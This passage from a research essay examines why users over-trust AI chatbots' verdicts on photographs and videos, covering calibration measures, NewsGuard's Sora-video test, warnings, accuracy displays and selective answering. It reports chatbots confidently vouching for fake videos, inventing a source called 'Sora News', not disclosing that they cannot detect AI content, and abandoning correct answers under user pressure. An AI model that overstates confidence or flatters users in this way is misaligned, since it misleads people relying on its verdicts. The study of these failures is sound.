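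The chatbot's name could also affect whether people accept its verdict. Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between advice labelled as coming from an AI and advice labelled as coming from people, but "AI" is a neutral label compared with "Grok". A user who dislikes Elon Musk might reject a correct answer from Grok and accept the same answer from ChatGPT, while an admirer might do the reverse. An experimenter could test this by showing people identical verdicts under different names. If the name changed how people responded, over-reliance measured with an unnamed AI would be a poor guide to over-reliance on any particular chatbot.

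### Why pictures leave users exposed

The students in the cockpit experiment had accurate gauges in front of them, and the radiologists had years of training. Someone checking a photograph of a stranger in another country usually has neither. If the chatbot gives the wrong city or year, the picture may contain nothing that reveals the error.

People struggle to recognise AI-generated images by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted difficult real and generated pictures. They averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and improved little with repeated attempts. Seeing examples seems to help somewhat. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 42% of AI images at first and 56% after seeing some examples.

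Feedback on individual answers might help more, but people rarely get it. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged videos, learned which answers were right and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set of videos and from 60% to 68% on another. Some of the improvement may have come from memory, and even after feedback, about a fifth of answers were wrong both times. Participants were also more confident than their accuracy justified. Someone this overconfident may take a chatbot's agreement as confirmation when both are wrong.

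A picture can also make a false story more believable before anyone consults a chatbot. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that people believed false headlines more when the accompanying images looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. If the chatbot then wrongly confirms the picture, its verdict supports what the user already believes, so the user has little reason to look further.

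The problem is worse for news that is still developing. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that chatbots can be very helpful with well-debunked myths but lack information about unfolding events, which people seem to ask about anyway. Corrections may also be getting rarer. Glauser reports that submissions of Community Notes fell substantially around the time the Grok bot launched on X in March 2025. The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall, but if users are asking Grok instead of writing notes, fewer people will learn that its verdict on a picture was wrong.

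## What an answer reveals about its own reliability

When a user has no Community Note or fact-check to consult, the chatbot's answer may be the only clue to how far to trust it. If chatbots' answers expressed more uncertainty about photographs than about written claims, a careful reader could notice and check the photographs by other means. The answers could express uncertainty with a percentage or a phrase such as "I can't tell", but this would help only if they did so mostly where the chatbot was often wrong.

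### Calibration error

Researchers usually measure the gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (*n*<sub>*m*</sub> / *n*) |*a*<sub>*m*</sub> − *c*<sub>*m*</sub>|

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *n*<sub>*m*</sub> is the number in bin *m*, *a*<sub>*m*</sub> is the share of those answers that are right, and *c*<sub>*m*</sub> is their average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

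Suppose a chatbot judges 100 written claims and 100 images, states 90% confidence every time, and gets 88 of the claims and 50 of the images right. Its calibration error is 0.02 for claims and 0.40 for images. Pooling the answers puts all 200 in one bin with 69% accuracy and an error of 0.21, which matches neither task's error. If only 5% of the questions were about images, as in Wack and Warren's sample of Grok queries, the pooled accuracy would be 86.1% and the error 0.039, so the chatbot would look well calibrated even though half of its image verdicts were wrong.

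Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A chatbot that always stated 70% confidence, and was right on 90% of claims and 50% of images, would have a pooled calibration error of zero on an equal mix of the two.

A second measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both chatbots in these examples score 0.5, because their stated confidence never changes.

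Real models can be uneven in this way. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that nearly all of its fifteen models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, but that at least one was severely overconfident on spatial questions.

### Twenty videos made with Sora

In *AI Fools Itself*, written for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested whether chatbots recognise AI-made videos and whether they warn users that they may fail to do so. They used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make 20 videos of false claims from NewsGuard's database, then used a free online tool to remove Sora's visible logo from a copy of each. They uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which made 40 tests per chatbot for each version.

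| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo | Disclosed that it could not detect AI-made content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

ChatGPT and Gemini vouched for a video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, saying that news sources were consistent with the event or confirmed it. Grok attributed one video, which still had its logo, to "Sora News", which does not exist.

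The failure rates include answers that declined to judge the video. A refusal would have warned the user, so the rates overstate how often users got a false verdict. The low disclosure figures suggest that refusals were rare, however. Every video was fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The test also included no written claims for comparison.

The disclosure figures are the most useful result for spotting a weak domain. OpenAI told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". Yet when the researchers asked about a video on digital IDs in Britain, ChatGPT answered, "The video does not appear to be AI-generated," without mentioning this limitation.

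NewsGuard made five images with Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and removed their visible watermarks. Gemini recognised all five. Google said it had announced verification only for content from its own AI. A "no" from Gemini about a Sora video was therefore much weaker evidence than a "yes" about a Google image.

Checking has become easier since then. In October 2026 Google opened a public website that checks for invisible watermarks from its own tools and those of OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. But Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, gave Gemini a picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot, and Gemini answered that the mascot had been added to a real photograph. Google's own tools had generated the whole picture.

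### Stated confidence on pictures and on text

Chatbots don't usually attach a confidence percentage to a verdict, so researchers prompt for one. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, gave ten models the same problems in two forms, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as an equation. Nine of the ten had a larger calibration error with images. The table gives five of them.

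| Model | Calibration error, images | Calibration error, text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 53.7% of the image problems right. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 97%. The exception, o3, is one of two models in the study that OpenAI trained to use images in their reasoning.

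Models may do less work on a problem when it is presented as an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to school mathematics questions averaged 617 characters when the question was text and 32 when it was a picture of the same text.

Other results suggest that models aren't always more overconfident on images. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) used the models' internal probabilities on questions about video and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally overconfident whether the answer options were text or visual, while Qwen2.5 was more uncertain about the visual ones. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that vision-language models are severely miscalibrated when they receive only text.

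Newer models can be much better calibrated, at least on a narrow task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, had 19 models judge 198 portraits as real or AI-made. The worst of the 14 models tested in June 2026, Llama 4 Maverick, stated 87.5% confidence on average but was 58.3% accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of five tested in July, was 92.8% accurate, and its average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points higher.

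Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which implies that it still averaged about 85% when the model was wrong. A user who saw "85%" on a single portrait would have had little reason to reject the verdict. The study also gave the models four labelled examples first and had no text task, so it can't show whether confidence would fall when a user moved from a rumour to a news photograph.

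Results were worse on the kind of pictures people submit in legal disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four models on 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-made ones. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it chose 5 on a seven-point confidence scale, but only 29% of the time when it chose 7. People's calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest of the four models, and 0.54 for both GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL.

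But the comparison with people is unfair to the models, because people saw equal numbers of real and fake pictures, while six-sevenths of the models' pictures were fake. The models never called a real picture fake, so on an equal mix GPT-5.1's accuracy would have been 66% instead of 42%. If its confidence had stayed the same, its error would have dropped to about 0.30. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Flash's error would have dropped to about 0.17, slightly lower than people's.

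A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with the particular image, even when it is well calibrated on average. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, replaced a small model's description of an image with a different one and checked whether its stated confidence changed. It barely changed in about 40% of cases, and in 82–90% for a version trained to be better calibrated. Confidence also didn't reliably fall after the model wrote something like "let me recheck".

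Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on each type of question. A confidence percentage learned this way could still warn a user that image verdicts are weak in general, but would not help them decide which image verdict to doubt.

### What readers take from a longer answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge from an answer's text whether it is right. They showed 122 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probability for its answer, which participants could not see. The table gives the AUC for each.

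| Model and type of question | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations did not convey this information, and readers did only slightly better than guessing.

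Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That result is weaker evidence of misplaced trust, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so someone with a fair idea of how the models usually performed could still have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

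A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). Readers lowered their estimates when an answer began "I am not sure", so changing how a chatbot expresses uncertainty could help.

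These models are old and the questions had no pictures, but there are signs of a similar gap with images. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that two small models had internal signals of error that their stated confidence did not reflect.

### Visual details that follow the verdict

A feature of an answer is evidence that the answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

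odds after seeing the feature = odds before × *P*(feature | right) / *P*(feature | wrong)

If a model gives a fluent paragraph with three visual details for 95% of its right verdicts and 95% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the paragraph should not change how likely the reader thinks the verdict is to be right. Readers who expect the model to behave like a person may assume a higher ratio, because a person who describes a photograph in detail has often studied it or looked it up. A language model can produce the same description whether or not its verdict is right.

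Kim and colleagues tested this on 3,738 explanations from their 19 models. Answers that mentioned excessive smoothness were 24.4 points more accurate than average on AI-made portraits, but 77.6 points less accurate on real photographs. Models mentioned smoothness when they called a portrait AI-made, whether or not they were right. None of the explanations cited intuition or admitted uncertainty, while 49.1% of people who did the same task reported relying on feeling or intuition.

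The details had some value. Verdicts of "AI" that mentioned smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that didn't. But a reader would need a large set of checked answers to learn this.

Some explanations barely describe the picture. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 96% of the reasons GPT-5.1 gave for calling an image real used stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible". All four models rated a fake picture of burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes as real, with confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. GPT-5.1 cited natural-looking textures and lighting, while one participant rejected the picture, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

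The details can also be wrong. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that most confident mistakes came from visual details that the model had misread or invented. A reader can check whether a licence plate is in the picture, and a Spanish plate makes it unlikely that the photograph was taken in California. Natural lighting doesn't help distinguish a real photograph from a good fake, because both can have it. A list of searches doesn't help either unless it links to results, as Copilot's invented report in the Tow Center test showed.

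### When asking again helps

Contradictions between answers are a more useful clue. A chatbot may judge a photograph and a screenshot of it differently, as in the Tow Center test, or change its answer with the language of the question, as ASL19's expert said of Grok. Taking a screenshot or translating the question doesn't change where a photograph came from, so if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

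A user who asks only once won't see that the answers conflict. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-made video of a wrecked airport spread on X, and DFRLab collected 312 of Grok's replies about it. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and different replies placed the airport in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

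If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the claim, two replies would disagree 43% of the time, which would alert the user. Both would wrongly confirm it 10% of the time. Asking twice helps when errors vary at random, but not when the same picture produces the same error every time. If a chatbot answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, two matching answers are right 69% of the time when its errors are independent, but only 60% of the time when they always repeat.

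Some current models repeat most of their errors when asked the same question again. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same portraits and instructions twice, only 1.5% of its answers changed, although about one in eight was wrong. Asking again would therefore have exposed few of its mistakes. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers, so a second attempt would have exposed more. Changing the four labelled examples had a larger effect. Over six runs, mostly with different examples, models changed their answer at least once on an average of 25.7% of the portraits.

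The second question should be neutral and asked in a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that models often give up correct answers when a user simply insists on a wrong one, so "Are you sure? I think it's Yemen" tests whether the model gives in to the user.

Asking another chatbot adds less than it seems to. In the study by Tan and colleagues, all four models missed the same 38.8% of the fake pictures, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. Dedicated detectors can share errors too. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, describes pictures that spread in late 2026 of Donald Trump kissing a woman. One detector rated an image "93% real" and another also called it real with "high" confidence, but a watermark check, which relies on a different kind of evidence, showed that OpenAI's tools had made the pictures.

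Asking again later can help for the same reason. Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note appearing under the airport video. It cited the note in 67 replies that called the video inauthentic, but a few later replies still described the video as real footage.

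## Warnings, accuracy displays and training for users

A chatbot's answer about a photograph rarely shows how likely it is to be wrong. The chatbot's developer can put a warning or an accuracy figure next to the answer, and teachers can show people where chatbots fail. These measures are meant to change what users believe about the answer or what they do next, without changing the answer itself.

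Making users more doubtful can do harm as well as good. The hypothetical users described earlier are right half the time on their own and switch to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements. With an AI that judges 85% of written claims and 45% of pictures correctly, they are right on 78 of 100 claims and 46 of 100 pictures. If a warning on every answer lowered the switching rate to 60%, they would be right on 71 claims and 47 pictures, a loss of seven and a gain of one. Even if they ignored the AI on every picture, they would be right on only 50 of 100, so a warning about pictures would do little good unless it led people to look for other evidence.

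### A notice that the AI can make mistakes

The simplest measure is a fixed notice that appears with every answer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, then saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other possible diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

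This study is weaker evidence against notices than its title suggests. Students in both groups seldom followed the advice, so the notice had little reliance to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was not clearly a mistake. The margin of error was wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds that a student would change their diagnosis.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot told to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered trust in it, but people came away about as convinced as before that they had been in the right. Lower reported trust is therefore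 not proof that a warning protects users.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. The table gives the percentage of disagreements in which participants switched to the AI's answer.

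| Form of the advice | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 |
| With the reminder | 71 | 44 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 |
| With the final answer left out | 58 | 37 |

Participants followed wrong advice less often with each of the three changes, but only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two columns. The benefit is uncertain because each participant saw just two logic questions and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

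The same people also estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. None of the changes significantly improved the ratio on this task. A reminder that works for text may therefore fail for pictures, although the tasks also differed in that people chose between options in the text task and gave a number in the picture task.

Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could follow the reminder. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, lists this experiment and the one with medical students as measuring reliance but not verification. Neither experiment can show whether a notice would lead someone to run a reverse image search.

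### A warning only for picture checks

A narrower warning would appear only when a user asks whether a photograph is genuine or its caption is true. It is meant to lower the user's expectations for that task without changing them for written claims. In the example above, it would prevent the loss of seven right answers on written claims.

No published experiment appears to have tested such a warning in a chatbot. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Chiang and Yin from 2021. In that experiment, a short text warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced over-reliance.

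Warning people about a particular danger also worked in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a study in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Beforehand, some of them read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about 48% without significantly lowering trust in AI, the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues found.

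However, a chatbot that gets a photograph's location wrong has no hidden aim for the user to resist. The question of where a photograph was taken also has one correct answer, whereas political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

Warning users to be sceptical without telling them which answers are wrong may even backfire. In two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau, of the German research centre TRR 318, participants sorted geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to the centre's summary, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*

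A narrow warning also depends on software recognising whether a question is about an image. People ask "is this true?" about both rumours and photographs, and many posts pair a written claim with a decorative picture. A warning triggered by every attached image would appear on many questions about text, while one triggered by words such as "photo" would miss many questions about captions.

### A measured accuracy figure

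A developer could tell users how often the system has been right on this kind of task, instead of giving a general warning. That figure comes from testing many answers, whereas a confidence percentage is the model's estimate for a single answer. Users may not notice the difference. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about confidence displays. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked.

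In the same paper's experiment, 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with different displays of confidence or sources, or with none. The displays had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This matters less for photographs, because people who ask about a photograph rarely learn the truth. But the experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether a confidence percentage would stop someone from sharing a picture.

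*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's decisions on puzzles in which they complete a pattern of shapes. Participants who saw the AI's predicted probabilities avoided 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% when they saw explanations written by a language model. They also agreed with fewer of its correct answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that showing probabilities works better than showing explanations.

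A true accuracy figure can also fail to persuade. In the experiment on computer-generated faces described earlier, people who knew that an AI was 90% accurate still rejected at least 28% of its correct answers. A figure from a standard benchmark may mean nothing to everyday users. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, would mean to them, and calls for simpler summaries of expected performance. A summary such as "right about the place for 45 of 100 recent news photographs" at least names the task and what counts as success.

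### Uncertainty in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its answer, where a reader is less likely to skip it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "There is an uncertainty, but..." did. Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers thought an answer was less likely to be correct when it began "I am not sure".

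More detail about the uncertainty can have the opposite effect. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The red shading made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for each step did not, but they made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Both effects would be bad for someone checking a photograph, who usually needs a source outside the chatbot. The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without increasing agreement.

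Language models often give wrong answers with little sign of doubt, as NewsGuard's test with Sora videos showed. A better-worded warning therefore helps only if the developer displays it on the tasks where the system is weak, whether or not the answer itself contains any sign of doubt.

### A short introduction with examples

Training given before people use the system typically explains how a chatbot works and shows some of its successes and failures, so that users will recognise risky questions later. Puppart and Aru tried this with 36 Estonian high-school students, who then solved mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. The training text included screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes and took about four minutes to read.

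Students who read the text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The sample is small, and the students who read the text did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group.

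More specific lessons may work better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people which kinds of questions GPT-3.5 tended to get right or wrong. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting its failures. Their accuracy at this rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied the descriptions they had been taught to questions that didn't fit them. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

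Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers on this kind of task / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers on this kind of task / right answers on this kind of task

They count an error ratio of 0.5 or more as high enough to teach. In the example with 85% accuracy on claims and 45% on pictures, the error ratio is 15/85, or 0.18, for claims and 55/45, or 1.22, for pictures, so the lesson "Check pictures elsewhere" easily qualifies. Its coverage is 79% if users ask about claims and pictures equally often, but only 16% if 5% of their questions are about pictures. The lesson would be correct and easy to remember, but most of the wrong answers the second group receives would still be about claims.

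An older experiment suggests that training can work with images. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people learned where an AI was strong or weak before using it. According to Stringham and colleagues, this training made people more accurate at classifying images but not at answering text questions. The images were photographs of roads, which show much of what people were asked to judge, whereas a news photograph often doesn't show where or when it was taken.

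Longer courses may do more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But trained users can still be misled. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult a version without such errors. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial doesn't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

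### Judging before seeing the answer

A chatbot could also ask users for their own judgement before it shows a verdict, to discourage them from accepting the verdict without thinking. Bo and colleagues had every participant answer first because they expected crowdworkers to rely on the AI too readily otherwise. No group saw the advice immediately, so their experiment can't show how much this step helped.

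In a related test, participants received advice without the final answer and had to work it out. On the jar photographs, this meant doing the last calculation themselves. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their first estimate.

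Puppart and Aru found a similar pattern with slower decisions. Students who took longer over wrong advice accepted less of it, and the same was true of correct advice. These are correlations, so the slower students may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Asking users "Do you think this is Gaza?" before giving a verdict would probably achieve little, because most could only guess. "Where did this photograph first appear?" would be a better question, because they would have to look for an earlier copy to answer it. The MIT Media Lab argues that systems that structure people's reflection may suit learning better than those that act as "authoritative answer machines". Such questions would take longer, though, and someone who wants a quick reply on X might ask another chatbot instead.

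### Separate names for separate tasks

A developer could also give the text checker and the picture checker different names, so that users judge each on its own record. The best evidence for this is the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, where giving each room its own named voice kept failures in the living room from changing people's trust in the other rooms.

However, the number of voices had no significant effect on how people used the automation. Lopez and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which distrust spread between drones even though they differed in colour, shape and size, so a new icon for the picture checker might not be enough.

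The result doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot, because the smart-home assistant announced each failure, while a chatbot that gets a photograph's location wrong usually sounds as if it has succeeded. Two names would help users keep separate records for text and images, but users would know of few image errors to record. A name such as "Photo Checker" might even lead them to think it is a specialist tool.

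In the opening example, a user overestimates accuracy on pictures by 40 points. By the estimates of Biswas and colleagues, experience with text would account for about 12 to 16 of those points. Even if a new name perfectly separated pictures from text in the user's mind, at least 24 points would remain, while an accuracy figure could in principle correct all 40.

### A sample warning for an out-of-context check

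Suppose a user uploads a news photograph and asks whether its caption is true. The chatbot thinks the caption is false but hasn't found the original. A useful warning might read:

> I'm not sure about this. I haven't found where the photo was first published. In last month's test, when this version called a news photo's caption false, it was right about half the time. You could look for an earlier copy with a reverse image search before you share this answer.

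The first sentence uses the wording that has worked best in experiments, and the second gives the specific reason for doubt. The third specifies what the number counts, because Warren and colleagues found that people read a bare percentage in conflicting ways. The last gives the user something to do about that doubt.

An accuracy display should show how often the kind of verdict the user received is right. With GPT-4o's error rates on XFacta, if one caption in ten were false, "false" verdicts would be right 45% of the time and "true" verdicts 99% of the time. Displaying the overall accuracy of 88% would reassure users who received a "false" verdict, although they most need a warning. The actual share of false captions among users' questions could be quite different, and the developer is best placed to estimate it by having people check a sample.

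No existing test can provide the number for a current chatbot. The Tow Center used only ten photographs, all with true captions, and XFacta's results come from old models. A tester needs about 380 "false" verdicts to estimate a rate near 45% to within 5 points either way. At the rates above, a chatbot would give that verdict for about one photograph in five, so the test would need roughly 1,900 photographs. A margin of 10 points needs only about 470 photographs, which is why the warning uses "about half" instead of "45%".

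The developer would have to pay for a new test whenever it changed the model or its search tools, since only the developer knows when that happens. The developer shouldn't choose the photographs, because it would benefit from easy ones. Fact-checking organisations could supply recent pictures and hold back their articles about them until the test was over. Otherwise the chatbot might find the answers online, as some did in Full Fact's trial.

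Each figure would need a date and a model version, and the developer should remove the figure when the version changes. GPT-5 was worse than the model it replaced at finding where photographs were taken, so an old figure could have misled users within weeks. Stringham and colleagues also found changes between models in mathematics. By their standard, GPT-3.5 had five weaknesses worth teaching users about on one set of school problems, while GPT-4o had one. Until a new test is finished, the warning can appear without its third sentence.

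### Ignored warnings, lost trust and unlabelled answers

People may stop noticing a warning that they see all the time. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs of this in a survey of 52 people, who rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them. On texts about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5. But texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12, so people were rating the influence of something they had not seen, and the scale can't have measured much. One participant said that a disclaimer increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limitations.

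Warnings may still lose their effect with repetition. Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, so they could not show what happens after months of use. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high. If 5% of questions are about pictures, a warning limited to those questions would appear on one answer in 20.

A warning about pictures could also lower trust in good answers about text, just as one faulty gauge lowered trust in the other gauges. The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered general trust in AI by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, and their margin of error makes a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. The training text in Puppart and Aru's study made students reject more correct answers, but it described ChatGPT's limitations in general.

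Lessons about particular uses seem to have less effect on other uses. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues gave Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about the risks. Both lowered people's intention to ask ChatGPT high-risk health questions, from 3.12 out of 5 in the control group to 2.42 with the animation and 2.69 with the images. Intentions for low-risk questions did not change. But general trust in ChatGPT fell, and the trial did not measure what people later did. A warning about a chatbot's picture checks is most likely to leave trust in its other work unchanged if it mentions only those checks.

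Labelling some answers could also make the unlabelled ones seem more reliable. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people may have agreed with the AI more because the words without red shading looked certain, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Similarly, in the smart-home experiment, failures in the living room raised trust in the other rooms only when all four shared a voice, which may be a reason to give the picture checker its own name.

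The remedy is to tell users what a missing warning means. Text answers could carry their own accuracy figure, so that users don't assume an answer without a warning is reliable. The problem is more serious when the software fails to recognise a picture check and shows no warning, because users who have learned to expect one would take its absence as a sign that the verdict is reliable. An experiment could measure this effect by randomly omitting the warning from some picture checks and comparing how often users accept wrong verdicts on those checks with how often a group that never sees warnings does.

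## Refusing, using search tools and showing where a picture came from

A warning leaves the chatbot's verdict on a photograph unchanged. A developer can also have the chatbot decline to judge, pass the question to a search tool or a person, or look for the picture's origin and show the user what it found.

### Answering only above a threshold

*Selective answering* means giving a verdict only when the system's confidence reaches a set threshold. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a method of this kind for vision-language models. It uses two measures, where *s* is the confidence and *τ* is the threshold:

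coverage = *P*(*s* ≥ *τ*)

error = *P*(wrong | *s* ≥ *τ*)

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong.

A hypothetical chatbot would judge 45 of 100 pictures correctly if it always answered. On 20 pictures its confidence is at least 90%, and it gets 18 right. On another 30 its confidence is between 70% and 90%, and it gets 15 right. On the remaining 50 its confidence is below 70%, and it gets 12 right.

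| Threshold | Coverage | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45 | 55 | 55% |
| 70% | 50% | 33 | 17 | 34% |
| 90% | 20% | 18 | 2 | 10% |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% removes 15 wrong verdicts but also 15 right ones, so it helps only if a wrong verdict does more harm than a right one does good.

Keeping the error rate low can mean leaving many claims unjudged. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a study in which keeping hallucinations below 5% meant declining to judge over 80% of claims about whether objects were in a picture. It is usually harder to establish where and when a news photograph was taken than to tell whether an object is in it.

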